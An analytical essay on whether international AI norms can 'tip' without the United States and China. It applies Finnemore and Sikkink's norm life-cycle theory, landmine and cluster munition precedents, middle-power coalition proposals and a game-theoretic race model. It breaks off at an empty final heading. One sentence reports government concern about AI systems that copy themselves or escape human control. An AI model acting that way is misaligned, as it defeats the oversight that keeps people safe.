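# Critical states and the tipping point for international AI norms

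## What the theory says about tipping points and critical states

An international norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave, such as the immunity of medical staff in war. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), an influential account of how norms spread, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argue that a new norm spreads slowly until a "critical mass" of states has adopted it. After that tipping point, other states adopt it much faster, many of them without domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink put the critical mass at roughly a third of all states, but add that certain "critical" states matter more than others.

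The theory's claim about critical states is awkward for governments now trying to agree on norms for artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If those two countries are critical states, support from a third of the world's governments may not be enough to reach the tipping point. However, the theory is much older than the technology, and its evidence comes mostly from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

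### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". The identity can be as broad as "state" or as narrow as "European state" or "liberal state", so a norm can hold in only one region or group of countries. Norms differ from other rules in their quality of "oughtness". States that break a norm meet disapproval, while those that follow it receive praise or, if the norm is thoroughly settled, no reaction.

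This definition separates the norm from the behavior it is supposed to explain. A government can act against a norm and still give evidence that the norm exists, because it feels obliged to justify itself. The 1998 article gives the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea. It would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against the mines.

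The life cycle has three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each one, for different reasons.

Emergence begins with what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper conduct who set out to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war. Empathy, altruism and belief in the idea explain the actions of norm entrepreneurs better than material gain does. They need a platform, either an organization built for the cause or a standing body such as the United Nations. The UN or the World Bank can pressure weak states, but a network of campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state and has to persuade it. In most cases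 an emerging norm must also be written into specific international rules before it can tip, since written rules define what counts as a violation. Women's suffrage is an exception because it began to cascade before any such rules existed.

The main actors in the cascade are states that have already accepted the norm, along with international organizations and campaign networks. They use praise, censure and sometimes material sanctions or rewards to press the remaining states to accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization and reject the word "contagion" as too passive.

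In the last stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm and conform to it, partly from habit and partly because professions such as law, medicine and soldiering train their members to take it for granted. Few people now argue about whether women should vote, for example.

Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement never did, although it was powerful and shared many organizers with the suffrage and anti-slavery campaigns.

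### The two hypotheses

Finnemore and Sikkink write that earlier researchers had shown that norms tip but had not explained why, and had offered no way to predict where or when it would happen. They therefore propose two "tentative hypotheses" drawn from existing case studies.

According to the theory, tipping "rarely occurs before one-third of the total states in the system" have adopted the norm. One-third is usually the minimum, though there may be exceptions, and reaching it does not guarantee that a norm will tip. The theory also holds that exact prediction is impossible because states differ in normative weight. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 193 members, so one-third would now be 65 states.

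The other hypothesis is that it matters which states adopt. A state can be critical in either of two ways.

- The norm's practical goal may depend on it. Finnemore and Sikkink's test is whether that goal would be compromised if the state stayed out. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. France and Britain both produced mines, and their decision in mid-1997 to back the ban "could well have contributed" to the cascade later that year.
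- It may have moral stature that moves others. South Africa under Nelson Mandela is the example. Its support for the landmine treaty carried great weight with other African states, and some weight worldwide.

The list of critical states changes from issue to issue, and one state can qualify on one ground and fail on the other.

A cascade needs the support of some critical states, but they need not be unanimous. The United States first supported a landmine ban and then refused the treaty, and the norm cascaded anyway. The United States became a hold-out, the term later sections use for a state that refuses a norm most others have accepted. This precedent is encouraging for anyone who hopes to establish AI norms without Washington or Beijing. But the theory still assumes that there are several critical states and that a few of them will support the norm. The landmine precedent does not cover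 a case where only two states are critical to a norm's goal and both refuse.

### The two cases, checked against the record

The figures for women's suffrage come from a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, gave women the vote between 1848, when an early American women's rights convention met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country granted women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland, none of them great powers, went first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

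If twenty states were a third of the total, there were about sixty states in 1930. But those twenty and the 48 later adopters make 68, so some of the later adopters must have been missing from the 1930 count. A new state that writes women's suffrage into its first constitution is following a norm, but it is not reversing earlier opposition.

For landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997, and that 124 states then "ratified" the treaty in December. The one-third figure fits UN membership that autumn, when 60 states were 32% of the 185 members (United Nations 1997).

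The second figure, 124 ratifications, needs correcting because only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius had ratified the landmine treaty by the end of 1997. A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, but it is bound only when it ratifies, usually after approval at home. The United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, the official record of the treaty, lists 121 signatures from the opening conference in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Kenya and Zambia signed later that month, bringing the total to 123. Maresca (2009), writing from the International Committee of the Red Cross in *A Global Ban on Landmines*, gives the same 121 signatures and three ratifications. Counts from the time vary by a trivial two or three signatures. The Arms Control Association's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, for example, has 122 states, plus the Holy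 See and two Pacific island dependencies.

| Date | What states had done | Number | Share of UN membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Declared support for a ban | 60 | about a third |
| 3–4 December 1997 | Signed the treaty | 121 | nearly two-thirds |
| End of 1997 | Ratified it | 3 | under 2% |
| 16 September 1998 | Ratified it | 40 | about a fifth |

(The shares are approximate because a few signatories, Switzerland among them, were not UN members at the time.)

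The 1997 cascade was one of signatures. Ratifications passed a third of the UN's membership only in early 1999, though that was still very quick. Democracy Now! (1998) reported that the treaty would enter into force faster than any major treaty in history. The 60 states of May 1997 had given political support but had not legally adopted anything, since no final text existed until September. The landmine case therefore shows that once a third of states had expressed support, many more did so within seven months. It is weaker evidence of how fast states bind themselves, and it does not yet show what they did with their mines.

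A footnote in the 1998 article suggests another way to locate the critical mass. Most treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications, and Finnemore and Sikkink propose that entry into force "may be a useful proxy" for the critical mass needed to say that a norm exists. Their own example sits badly with this. The landmine treaty required 40 ratifications, about a fifth of states, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999, some fifteen months after the rush to sign. The proxy thus gives a smaller number than the one-third rule and a date well after the cascade had begun. One could answer that a norm may exist before it tips, so the two measures need not agree on the number. The late date is harder to explain away. Negotiators pick the ratification figure before anyone has ratified, and it tells us at least as much about their bargaining as about how norms spread. (Whether a third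 is a real threshold at all is a separate matter, which two illustrative cases cannot settle.)

### Why followers follow

After the tipping point, states that had no interest in a norm begin to accept it. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to what it means to belong to a society of states. Once enough states, and enough critical ones, endorse a norm, following it becomes part of being a proper state. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three motives for giving in to this peer pressure.

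Legitimation is the most political of the three motives. A government known as a "rogue state" loses trust and credibility abroad. It may also lose them at home, because citizens judge their rulers partly by what they see in other countries and what those countries say about their own. The article cites the changes of regime in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe as cases where this played a part. Conformity leads states to copy their peers to show that they belong. Esteem matters because leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes largely from psychology experiments on individuals, and the authors concede that findings about esteem are difficult to apply to states.

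If states follow norms to secure their standing, those least sure of it should follow most eagerly. The article cites Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because Japan felt insecure about its place as a political leader. The same reasoning implies that a confident great power has the least to gain from following norms. Finnemore and Sikkink do not draw that conclusion, but it follows fairly directly, and it would make the states that matter most to some norms the hardest to socialize. Rejection by the leading powers could also limit a norm's spread, because norms tend to spread further when countries that others see as successful hold them. The history of women's suffrage is a reason not to make too much of this, since the first states to adopt it were not leading powers.

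The content of the norm also matters. The article collects several proposals: that clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, that it helps if a new norm resembles an accepted one, and, from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to harm is short. A landmine ban fits all of these proposals. It prohibits a single type of weapon, and campaigners could show photographs of the harm that weapon does.

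### Two meanings of "tip"

In the 1998 article, a norm tips when its adoption starts to spread by itself. People may also say a norm has tipped when it has achieved its goal, such as getting mines out of the ground or keeping dangerous AI systems from release. One can happen without the other. The landmine norm passed the 1998 article's tipping point while the Arms Control Association was listing the United States, China and Russia among the states that had not signed.

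The theory doesn't quite separate a norm's spread from the achievement of its goal. The one-third rule concerns spread, while the practical test for a critical state is whether its absence would ruin the goal. That test doesn't show that the norm needs such a state in order to spread, and the American refusal in 1997 suggests that it may not. Suppose 150 countries required developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but none of those countries had a frontier developer. The norm would have spread very widely, yet the models would be released exactly as before. Two people who disagree about whether AI norms can tip without the United States and China may therefore both be right, if one means that the norms spread and the other that they achieve their goal.

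The word "adopt" is also ambiguous. Finnemore and Sikkink use "accept", "adopt", "support" and "endorse" almost interchangeably when they describe how states respond to a norm. For AI norms, it is safer to distinguish three steps. A state endorses a norm when it votes for a text, signs it or joins a list of supporters. It adopts the norm by making it national policy or law, and complies by acting on it. The first two steps can be decades apart even when a state means well. The Marshall Islands signed the landmine treaty in December 1997 and, according to United Nations records, ratified it in March 2025.

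The two AI powers, the United States and China, jointly endorse an AI norm when both state it, in one text or in matching texts. A readout, which is one government's own published account of a meeting, is not a joint endorsement, because the other government may not have agreed to any of it. Similarly, 65 names under an AI declaration do not satisfy the one-third rule as worded, because they are endorsements and the rule requires adoption. However, the 60 states in the landmine example had also done no more than endorse.

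## The case that AI norms can tip without the United States and China

People who think AI norms can tip without the United States and China mostly argue from weapons treaties. Groups of small and middle-sized states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area) in 2008, against the wishes of the United States, Russia and China. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want to use the same method. Since 2025, advocates of a coalition of "middle powers", meaning states with some international influence but no frontier AI of their own, have made a related argument about advanced AI.

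The argument is that a willing majority would leave any forum in which one state can block the rest, and write a clear rule without the objectors. The rule would change what governments expect of a respectable state. Refusing it would damage a state's reputation, alliances or trade, and in time the states that refused would change their conduct without ever signing.

### Leaving the forum

Autonomous weapons pick and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers. The CCW works by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so one government can block a decision that all the others support. At a five-day meeting in March 2022, Russia refused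 to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions had kept its representatives from reaching Geneva, and procedure took up two of the days.

That episode appears in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, which urged states to negotiate elsewhere. They could meet outside the United Nations, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or start from the UN General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch credits all three treaties to the same features: a common purpose, decisions by vote, firm deadlines and openness to small states and campaign groups. The common purpose depends partly on who takes part. In the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, which the political scientist Petrova studied in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), the first invitations required governments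 to commit themselves to the goal, so states that wanted no treaty could not come and dilute it.

Neither campaign waited for majority support before starting separate talks. According to Petrova, 29 states, 15% of the total, supported an immediate landmine ban when Canada indicated in April 1996 that it would call its own meeting. For cluster munitions, the number of supporting states rose from 8 to 30 during ten days of a CCW conference in November 2006, just before Norway announced a separate process. Governments could then sign declarations of support while the talks continued. The first cluster munitions declaration had 46 supporters in February 2007 and 65 by that May, and a second had 82 in February 2008.

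By that measure, the campaign on autonomous weapons is well ahead. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. When the CCW's members met in November to decide, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

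The UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia objected, and by half past three both were gone. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Løvold, who clearly favors a treaty, concludes that states serious about legal rules "will now have to pursue them elsewhere".

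The 98 might not follow. A government risks little by supporting a treaty that Moscow or Washington can veto, but it may risk more by signing one that they have rejected. The dispute is also an imperfect test of whether AI norms can tip without the United States and China, because Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not mention China.

### What draws states in

Richard Price's *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine campaign, explains how people without armies or money could change what governments wanted. Campaigners collected and publicized evidence of what mines did to civilians. They attached the proposed ban to rules that armies already accepted, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers, a technique Price calls grafting. They also shifted the burden of proof from critics, who had needed to explain why an army should give up a lawful weapon,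 to armies, which now had to explain in public why they needed a weapon that kept maiming farmers after the war ended.

Human Rights Watch takes the same approach to autonomous weapons. It argues that machines lack the judgment and compassion that the laws of war presuppose, and it wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that inherently lack "meaningful human control" or that target people, and regulates all others. The proposal grafts well onto existing law, but its rule is less clear than a landmine ban. It is easy to tell whether an army stocks mines, but control over a weapon is a matter of degree, and governments will disagree about how much is meaningful.

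Price's account explains why governments listened, but it does not fully explain why so many of them joined before there was a crowd to follow. Petrova argues that they wanted to lead and to be praised for it. In this view, a norm can take off because great powers oppose it, whereas scholars usually say that norms emerge either because great powers back them or despite their opposition. *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*, a related paper by Petrova, describes the superpowers as a "foil". African and Latin American governments could show their independence and their humanitarian credentials by backing a ban that the United States resisted, and campaigners encouraged them to compete for the credit. A state earns more praise for signing despite American pressure than for signing after Washington has.

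This departs from Finnemore and Sikkink, whose cascade begins later and depends on states copying their peers and pressing the laggards. If Petrova is right, an American or Chinese refusal to accept an AI norm could even help to recruit other states. However, both of Petrova's main cases are campaigns that succeeded, so they show that opposition can help a norm but not how often it does. Petrova also compares how states ratified other treaties, including the Arms Trade Treaty, which provides a little more evidence. The idea is also harder to apply to AI, because a government that defies Washington may depend on American chips and models for its offices, hospitals and companies, whereas governments that defied it over landmines gave up a cheap weapon they could easily do without.

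### How pressure works on a state that has refused

Praise has little effect on a government that has already refused to join. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower describes how campaigners can instead exploit the gap between the government's words and its actions, a process scholars call rhetorical entrapment. American officials had agreed that landmines cause terrible harm to civilians. Campaigners and members of the American political elite kept quoting such statements back to them, along with new facts about the harm. An official in that position can deny the harm, which is hard to do credibly, or explain why the United States must be an exception, which leads critics to demand evidence. The easiest way to quiet the critics is often to give up part of the practice. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow the ban almost entirely without joining the treaty, though the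 Trump administration reversed that policy in 2020.

Alliances also put pressure on states that stay outside a treaty. The landmine treaty forbids its members to help anyone use mines, so an ally that has joined cannot fully take part in an operation that relies on them. The hold-out must then plan around its allies' obligations or fight without those allies. Trade can add similar pressure, since a company that makes a banned weapon loses every customer whose government has joined the ban. Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW's annual meeting that delaying a treaty gives makers of autonomous weapons time to "achieve commercial viability", and that a treaty would help to prevent an arms race by "stigmatizing the removal of human control".

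In *Norms without the Great Powers*, Bower claims that the mine ban changed the behavior of both members and non-members, including major military powers. In his account, many hold-outs now engage with a rule that they officially reject, and some accept that they should give up mines one day. But E-International Relations' *Review* of the book notes that some non-members look for other legal arrangements that would let them keep using mines under certain conditions. Hold-outs from a future treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly point to the CCW's vague "instrument" as proof that they already accept international rules.

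The American case is a doubtful guide to AI for two reasons. First, it was slow. The 2014 announcement came 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, and AI systems change greatly in far less time. Second, it depended on people inside the United States who could criticize their government and expect an answer. Chinese officials face much less criticism of that kind at home, so Bower's mechanism would lack one of its main parts there. Pressure from abroad might still have some effect, because Beijing cares about its standing with developing countries.

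### Proposals for a middle-power coalition

A weapons treaty would leave most of AI untouched. Two plans for middle powers go further, and they ask for very different things.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier AI together, citing as precedents CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries set up jointly. They would start far behind. The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, and expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against nearly $100 billion for China. Members of the partnership would keep more of their sovereignty and, according to the blueprint's summary, "have more weight in shaping global AI governance". The blueprint proposes no norm of its own,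 but it matters here because members would be making rules for their own frontier developer as well as for foreign companies. The partnership could also add a third competitor to the AI race, a drawback for anyone who wants the race to slow down.

The other plan is for a binding agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The middle-power plan would check compliance in a similar way, but it does not assume that either superpower joins at the start.

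The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The delay protects the first states to sign, which would otherwise annoy the superpowers before having any means of influencing them. It also lets each government see that others are willing to join. Unlike the one-third rule, which counts states, this threshold depends on their economic output and population. The population requirement may be harder to meet, since the European Union has roughly a sixth of the world's output but only about a twentieth of its people.

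Once the agreement was in force, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Penalties would rise with the danger of a non-member's research, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would agree on red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together, making their threats more predictable and spreading any retaliation among them. As more states joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow. Eventually one superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first, and the other would then face everyone else alone.

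This resembles a cascade, but it is driven mostly by material pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink do include sanctions among the means of socialization. Still, a government that gives in to an embargo may not think the rule is right, and it has reason to cheat if it can do so in secret.

### A ban among states that have nothing to give up

Critics could object that states without frontier developers or advanced autonomous weapons would only be promising not to do what they cannot do anyway.

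Defenders of the view reply that a rule can restrain more than the makers of a technology. The declaration that began the cluster munition process covered use, transfer and stockpiling as well as production. A state that cannot design an autonomous weapon may still buy one, station it on its territory or supply parts for it. Developers of civilian AI likewise need customers abroad, and some of the machines and components they depend on come from countries that could join a coalition.

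The strength of this reply depends on whether the harm comes from using a system or from building it. Autonomous weapons do harm when somebody uses them, and many of the armies that might do so belong to states that could join a treaty. Each state that stays out of the market directly prevents some of that harm. With superintelligence, the feared harm comes from building the system at all, so a customer boycott helps only if it hurts the developer enough to make it stop. A superpower that expects a permanent lead over everyone else may decide that it can withstand the losses. The middle-power plan warns that even full economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is near, and it would let members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent armed attack, with a right to defend themselves. The argument then rests on the threat of force against the two countries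 best able to resist it, and the landmine campaign is no precedent for that.

So the view relies on different meanings of "tip" for different norms. For autonomous weapons, it relies mainly on the theory's own meaning, a norm that spreads by itself, and on Bower's finding that hold-outs partly conform. Partial conformity helps there because every army that keeps humans in control makes some attacks less dangerous to civilians. For a ban on superintelligence, tipping has to mean that the ban achieves its goal, since a single developer that continues can defeat it, however many states have joined.

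## The case that the United States and China must agree first

If a single developer can defeat a ban on superintelligence, it seems natural to begin with the two countries where most of the leading developers are. People who favor this approach often conflate the claim that an AI norm cannot tip unless both the United States and China accept it with the claim that their agreement would be enough to start a cascade. Either claim could be true without the other. The two countries might be indispensable and still persuade nobody else, or they might be able to start a cascade that other countries could have started without them.

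### Whether the goal fails without them

The claim that both powers are necessary rests on the theory's practical test for a critical state, which is whether the norm's goal would be compromised without that state's support. Finnemore and Sikkink call French and British support "simply essential" to the near-universal acceptance of the first Geneva Convention in Europe in the 1860s. A rule protecting army doctors would have done little for the wounded if two of the continent's main military powers had ignored it.

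One possible AI norm would prohibit building more capable systems until developers know how to control them. The United States and China can each restrain themselves or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how much each government values each outcome, with the American value first.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
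| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if China races, it gets 1 instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 that mutual restraint would bring. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a hundred other states adopt the norm. If they do nothing else, the payoffs stay the same and both powers still race. If they also withhold trade and praise, lowering each power's payoff from racing by 0.5, racing alone is still worth 3.5, which is more than 3. Restraint becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if the reduction exceeds 1. Each of the hundred states would have to contribute slightly more than 0.01 on average, but their influence varies widely because a few supply chips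 or buy a great deal of software and most do neither.

The penalty for racing must also fall on both powers. If racing reduced the United States' payoff by 2 and left China's unchanged, the United States would restrain itself and China would race, leaving them with payoffs of 0 and 4 respectively. An American government that foresaw this would resist the pressure from the start. This is a real danger for campaigners, because public criticism has more effect in Washington than in Beijing.

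The theory has an answer to this example. Finnemore and Sikkink write that campaigners for a norm try to change the other players' "utility function", meaning what those players want. A government that came to see racing as shameful, or as a danger to its own people, would no longer value it at 4. The example therefore shows that the two powers' restraint is necessary for this goal, but not that they must agree *first*. Anyone who hopes to obtain that restraint from outside has to explain where a penalty above 1 would come from. The middle-power plan for a ban on superintelligence tries to supply that penalty through embargoes.

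The example also does not show that a norm needs both powers to spread. A cascade needs only some of the critical states, so one of the two could be enough. In the table, though, if only one power holds back, the other gets its best result and the race continues.

### What would hold an agreement together

A promise between the two powers would not change the payoffs either, since each would still gain 1 by breaking it. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) starts from the premise that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. It therefore proposes a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

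In the table above, even a government that is certain its rival will hold back does best by racing, which earns it 4 rather than 3. But that 4 is reasonable only if winning the race alone would be a good result. A government that feared losing control of its own system might value winning alone at only 2. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

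This gives other states more influence. If they impose a penalty of 0.5 on racing, which made no difference in the original table, the confidence each power needs falls from a half to a quarter. Much of the disagreement over whether other states matter therefore depends on how dangerous the two governments believe winning would be.

Even with the original numbers, the two powers could restrain each other if they faced the same choice repeatedly. A government that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but if its rival responds by racing from then on, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain as long as the government values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This favors dealing with the two powers directly, since the main punishment for cheating is that the other power starts to race again, and no coalition of middle powers can threaten that.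 The threat works only if each side can detect cheating quickly and a short lead does not decide the contest permanently.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of a set of essays by participants, Sisson argues that the two countries have a "special responsibility" to protect civilians because they lead in developing and spreading AI. The main difficulty, at least for weapons, is detecting violations. Colin Kahl, another American participant, points out that inspectors would struggle because the same software may sit in military and civilian networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference might also expose military secrets. Kahl suggests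 measures that need less intrusive checks, such as notifying each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and requiring a human to authorize any use of weapons when American and Chinese ships or aircraft meet in peacetime.

### Would other states follow?

The idea behind the second claim is usually hegemonic socialization. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, argue that a hegemon, meaning a state that dominates the international system, does more than reward and punish. It can also change what leaders in weaker states believe, until they accept its ideals as their own. Ikenberry and Kupchan studied American diplomacy after both world wars and British rule in India and Egypt, and they examined three hypotheses about when this happens:

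- It happens mainly after wars and political crises, when the international order is in flux and ruling coalitions at home have broken up.
- The beliefs of elites matter more than those of the public.
- It usually follows coercion. Material pressure or reward comes first, but the beliefs that result go beyond what the incentives alone can explain.

On this account, an AI norm stated by the two strongest powers would spread because other governments depend on those powers and because officials come to think the powers are right. A joint norm might do better than one from a single power, since a government that disliked it could not turn to the rival for support. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, expects something similar for military AI, writing in a reply to Sisson that dealings between the two countries "will set precedents for the rest of the world"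 and that agreed red lines could work like taboos.

The theory fits the AI case badly, however. It describes one dominant state with one set of ideals, whereas the United States and China are rivals who would agree on a few sentences of text and disagree about much else. Nor has there been a war or collapse of the kind that preceded the American cases. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that a crisis may be the missing condition, and that rapid progress may become politically possible only once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. If so, an agreement reached in calm conditions could do little to start a cascade, while the same text might spread quickly after a disaster.

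Finnemore and Sikkink also treat hegemonic socialization as only one case of norms spreading from countries that others see as successful, since a state can look successful without dominating anyone. The support of both AI powers would make a norm prominent, but the theory does not imply that two states are enough.

### How much the two powers already agree on

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of possible common ground. The researchers start from the view that cooperation is "crucial" because the two countries lead the world in AI investment, research and deployment, and they ask where talks might succeed.

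They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. From these they took 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its audience at home. Two researchers then judged separately whether the overlap on each topic was strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

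The overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the systems they deal with. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, bias, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy, liability and risk assessments.

Some of the moderate overlap is weaker than the label suggests. Both sides test AI models for dangerous chemistry, for example, but a Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", together with gambling and pornography, while American documents addressed how much a model would help somebody build a weapon. Chinese documents expressed some concern about systems that copy themselves or escape human control, but American ones discussed this far more. Agreement was thus strongest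 on ordinary product quality, where restraint requires little sacrifice, and weaker on the dangers that make agreement between the two powers seem indispensable.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend matching each topic to a suitable forum. The governments would discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would deal with reliability in commercial products, and unofficial dialogues would take up newer ideas such as registering large models.

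The sample limits what one can conclude. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from federal agencies and the White House, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. To a large extent, the study compares a former American administration with Chinese industry. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the order was rescinded, but they expect some continuity in American policy. They also warn that talks are not necessarily most valuable where the two sides share common ground.

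### The case against bargaining with Beijing

Some American analysts accept that China matters greatly but doubt that their government should seek an agreement with it. Bill Drexel makes this case in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He rates the prospects for cooperation with China on catastrophic AI risk as "medium-low", the highest rating among the report's four areas. He rates the prospects as "low" for both military norms and bioethics, and "negligible" for the use of AI to strengthen the state.

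Drexel objects partly because an agreement would do little to change how Chinese engineers work. Governments can influence catastrophic risk through diplomatic agreements, industry forums and the safety culture of their own developers, and Drexel thinks China's poor safety culture is the greatest risk of the three. If more of the world used American AI, fewer people would depend on Chinese systems. Drexel also argues that American warnings about catastrophe have annoyed developing countries that want the technology and allowed China to offer them a more hopeful vision. Drexel still wants quiet diplomacy on AI safety to continue, along with work on norms for military AI and nuclear command.

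Drexel in effect rejects the idea that the two powers should negotiate as equals. On this view, a power with a decisive lead can set the rules by itself, and the dangerous situation is near-equality with an uncooperative China, because each side would cut corners. This is closer than joint endorsement to Ikenberry and Kupchan's single hegemon. Its weakness is that it requires a large and lasting lead. An Associated Press report published by ABC News in September 2026, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, described Chinese models as gaining ground even among American companies, despite restrictions on China's access to the best chips. If American customers choose Chinese models, a strategy of spreading American models seems unlikely to keep Chinese ones out of other countries.

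### What each government has wanted

Washington's public position in 2025 and 2026 leaves little room for a strong international authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralized control of AI. Trump has argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake America and, according to ABC News, has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes an American approach that relies on private enterprise and alliances among democracies.

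China has called for more international AI institutions and would prefer to have them in Shanghai. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and that an action plan on AI governance followed. Just Security regards the plan mainly as a sign of China's direction. The plan is less detailed than the American action plan of the same month, and it presents China as a champion of multilateralism, in contrast to American export controls.

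A year later, 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's membership, had signed an agreement to establish the organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. This is a respectable start, but the aims Xinhua lists, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", do not limit what any developer may build. The signatures show that China can recruit members for an institution, but they are little evidence of whether those members would follow China on a demanding rule.

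Despite these positions, the United States and China could still share a norm without giving power to a central body. They could publish matching texts or, as they have tried to do in 2026, reach understandings at summits. The positions cast more doubt on the claim that a cascade would follow, because somebody would have to press the remaining governments to accept the norm. Washington does not want a UN body to do that for AI, and American allies are unlikely to take instructions from an organization in Shanghai.

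Prominent people in both countries say that cooperation is necessary, but they mean different things by it. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and that the United States should keep its chip restrictions in the meantime. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times agreed in an editorial, *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), that no country could deal with the risks alone. But according to ABC News, the same newspaper had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". For Beijing, mutual restraint with the chip controls in place could mean staying permanently in second place. China might then value mutual restraint at less than 3, and would prefer the race if that value fell below 1.

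### Rules made by two powers

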